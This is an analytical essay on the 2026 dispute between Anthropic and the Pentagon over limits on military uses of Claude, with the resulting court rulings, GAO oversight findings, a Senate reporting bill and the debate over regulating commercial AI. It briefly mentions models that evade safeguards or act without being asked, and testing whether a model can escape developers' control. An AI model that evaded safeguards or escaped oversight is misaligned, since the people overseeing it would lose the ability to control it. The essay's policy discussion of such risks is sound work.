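Few laws cover military AI, so a supplier's contract is one of the few ways anyone outside government can limit it. Anthropic tried to do so in 2026. Its model Claude had been the first frontier model on classified US government networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person's involvement.

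In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Relations with Anthropic were already poor, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. A senior Pentagon official took this as a sign that the company might disable its software, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The table draws mainly on Liang's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) and on Bot Mutiny's account of the appeal court's opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

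| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and OpenAI announces its own deal with the Pentagon |
| 3–6 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
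| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the government's actions |
| 8 April | The federal appeal court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend a separate designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the government acted unlawfully |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the separate designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

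The government usually applies the supply-chain risk label to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She struck down the designation under the narrower law. She also blocked Trump's ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

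The D.C. Circuit case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that the definition covers anyone who might alter a product so that it stops doing its job, whatever their motives. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training. They accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

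The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), Samuel Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, as does Lin's ruling against the other designation.

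The two courts disagreed about the government's motive as well as about two statutes. The Pentagon may have only wanted a more obliging supplier, as any demanding customer would, or it may have used a security law to punish a critic and discourage other companies from objecting to military AI. Punishment seems the more likely motive for the ban on all business with contractors, since the ban had nothing to do with whether Claude would work in a Pentagon system.

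### Whether a supplier should limit lawful uses

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues more carefully that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, elected officials should set the terms of war because they answer to voters. The D.C. Circuit's majority also worried that a heavily restricted model might shut down mid-operation.

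This argument is serious, even for a public choice theorist, because Anthropic's executives answer to investors, and nobody would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. The government's lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. A buyer who can't inspect a product has more reason to worry about what the maker might do to the product.

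But "lawful" is a weak limit where Congress has passed few laws. American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. An AI system that combined millions of these records could amount to mass surveillance without clearly breaking any statute. The government's own lawyers usually decide first whether a programme is legal, and voters can't punish officials for a secret programme. The case for leaving these decisions to elected officials is much weaker because Congress has made so few of them.

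The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation. The judges gave more weight to the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war than to what they described as a fairly contained loss to one company, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They left out the effect on other suppliers in that comparison. Seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Avril Haines, later argued that the ruling threatens every defence contractor.

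A supplier's refusal can't stop a government if a rival will agree. If n developers could each do the job, and each would refuse with probability r regardless of what the others did, the chance that the government finds a willing one is

1 − rⁿ

With five developers that are each 80 per cent likely to refuse, the chance that at least one agrees is 67 per cent. If the threat of blacklisting lowers the likelihood of refusal to 50 per cent, that chance rises to 97 per cent. These figures assume that developers decide independently. The real ones could see what happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI still reached its deal within hours. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Leaving AI unregulated therefore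 does little to keep it out of dangerous government programmes.

### Whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

If companies can't limit military uses, the Pentagon's internal rules matter more. A 2021 memo set out six nonbinding tenets of "responsible AI", which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026, examined how well the Pentagon was applying them.

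GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). But nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, and some projects were at an early stage.

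Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The four that had found none may be a bigger worry, because a team that looks for risks will usually find some.

GAO warned that ten cases can't show how common these problems are. Even if it had picked them at random, three uncertain answers out of ten could mean that anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects had the same problem. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher.

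The findings about staff and meetings don't depend on the sample. The division that promotes the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the council that oversees them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan for applying the tenets were unfinished. Public choice theory predicts this sort of neglect, since an agency gains little by paying people to slow down its own projects. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the council's role and deal with the staff shortage but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

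GAO ran its survey in the summer of 2025, so its survey doesn't cover the strategy that Hegseth issued the following January. That strategy calls for an "AI-first" military and redefines responsible AI, so that the Pentagon should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Under the new definition, Anthropic's two prohibitions would make Claude less responsible. Hegseth gave a clear example of the attitude that Tabarrok predicted when he said in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

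Still, commanders have a selfish reason to care about misalignment, because a weapon that doesn't do what they intend is dangerous to its own side. They have no such reason to avoid uses that outsiders would call misuse, such as spying on citizens, if the system does what they want. Military ambition therefore contributes more directly to misuse risk than to misalignment risk. It increases misalignment risk mainly by making officials accept less testing to keep up with a rival.

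### The drone command and Congress

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' separate drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Creating such a command requires legislation, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

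Much of the command's work would be to buy cheap drones in large numbers, and drones do not necessarily choose their own targets. The command's political effect may last longer than any particular weapon. The Pentagon wants the services to create career fields for robotics, so thousands of officers could eventually owe their promotions to unmanned weapons. They and the drone manufacturers would be an organised group with a strong reason to resist limits. Callander's race between regulators and a growing industry could then also take place inside the government.

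Congress has so far shown more interest in supervising the suppliers. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of deciding it is material. They would have to disclose cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being asked to.

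As Tabarrok would expect, these reporting duties fall on companies rather than commanders. But they would give a powerful customer information about misalignment that has been hard to obtain under the public laws. The bill might cover OpenAI because of its agreement with the Pentagon, depending on the deal's value. If so, the company would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which fell outside California's definition of an incident.

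The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants to limit the military's own use of AI. In its *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus asks Congress to add the limits to the annual defence bill. The bill is a sensible choice because Congress passes one every year and the Pentagon needs it. But the contractors and generals who want other things in the bill will also lobby, and few voters will follow the details.

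### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported the same month that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

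Even a written promise of human involvement could mean very little. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list is involved in the decision, but the software has largely determined it. According to Fox News, the US military already says that people make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the Iran conflict, so the promise might not require it to change anything.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. Inspectors could count missiles under the nuclear treaties, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Governments do sometimes abandon a dangerous use, as the US did when it gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before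 the treaty. That decision was easier because the generals did not think the weapons were very useful, whereas few generals think that about AI.

### Whether regulating companies makes military AI worse

David Mathers replied to Tabarrok that regulating companies and militarising AI are separate choices, and that slowing commercial AI also slows military AI.

A simple model shows how far the two men really disagree. Suppose a rule slows commercial progress by r, and military progress depends on commercial progress for a share s. Suppose also that the government responds by spending enough to add k to military progress. The change in the speed of military progress is then

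k − s × r

If r is 20 per cent, s is 60 per cent and the government does not respond, military progress falls to 88 per cent of its old speed and commercial progress to 80 per cent. Military progress has therefore sped up by about 10 per cent relative to commercial progress. This example fits both Tabarrok's prediction of a relative speed-up and Mathers's prediction of an absolute slowdown.

The absolute speed of military progress matters more to someone who fears autonomous weapons. Slower progress in civilian medicine doesn't make a battlefield drone more dangerous. Tabarrok's argument requires k to be larger than s × r, which here means that the rule must cause the government to add more than 12 points to military progress.

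The Anthropic dispute suggests that s is high for frontier models. After blacklisting Claude, the Pentagon turned to other companies' models instead of building its own. The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the military's need for each new version, and said it can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four developers worth up to $200 million each, while one of Wei and colleagues' experts thought a single training run might cost $1 billion. Commercial customers and investors mostly pay for the technology the military is buying. Cheap drones are different because they can run on small models that a rule for frontier developers would not cover.

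Tabarrok's best reply would be that exemptions can favour the military. If a rule stops a developer from releasing a model to the public but lets it sell the same model to an army, defence contracts become more attractive and the army gets a tool that nobody else has. A rule on training is less likely to have this effect because it applies before the developer has chosen its customers. The EU's exemption for purely military systems leaves some room for such a shift, but a developer would have to give up civilian sales of the model in Europe to benefit fully.

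### Looking for a case

Showing that regulating private companies causes military expansion would take an example where the regulation came first and led to the expansion. The table lists four places where military AI has grown quickly or where the rules on companies are unusually strict.

| Place | Main rules on private AI | Military AI or defence build-up | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
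| United States | No comprehensive federal law, state disclosure laws from 2026 | Project Maven, which finds objects in military images, from 2017 | Rivalry with China |
| China | Rules on public generative AI services from 2023 | National AI plan with military aims from 2017 | Rivalry with the US |
| European Union | AI Act from 2024 | Rapidly rising defence budgets from 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
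| Ukraine | No comprehensive AI law | Drones in very large numbers from 2022 | The same invasion |

The main rules did not come first in any of these cases. The American sequence is especially awkward for Tabarrok's argument. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order in January 2025, before the $200 million contracts and the AI-first strategy, so military use accelerated while federal regulation weakened. SB 53, a Californian disclosure law, took effect in the same month that Hegseth issued his strategy, but there is no sign that the two were connected. The dates for nuclear power and weapons did not fit the argument very well either.

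Four prominent cases can't rule out the effect, and most AI rules are too new to have caused much. But rivalry and war explain the growth of military AI without regulation as a cause, so Mathers has the stronger argument so far.

The closest precedent for Tabarrok's argument is US encryption policy. In the early 1990s the US classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, partly because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies and civil liberties groups fought the restrictions, and the government lifted most of them in 2000. The wish to spy led to the regulation rather than resulting from it, but the regulation did make spying easier by leaving many people with weaker protection.

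Relative speed matters in a case like this because the civilian technology is a defence against the government's technology. An AI rule could have the same effect if it denied companies the best tools for finding security flaws while intelligence agencies continued to use them. A rule that requires developers to test whether a model can escape their control does not remove any such protection.
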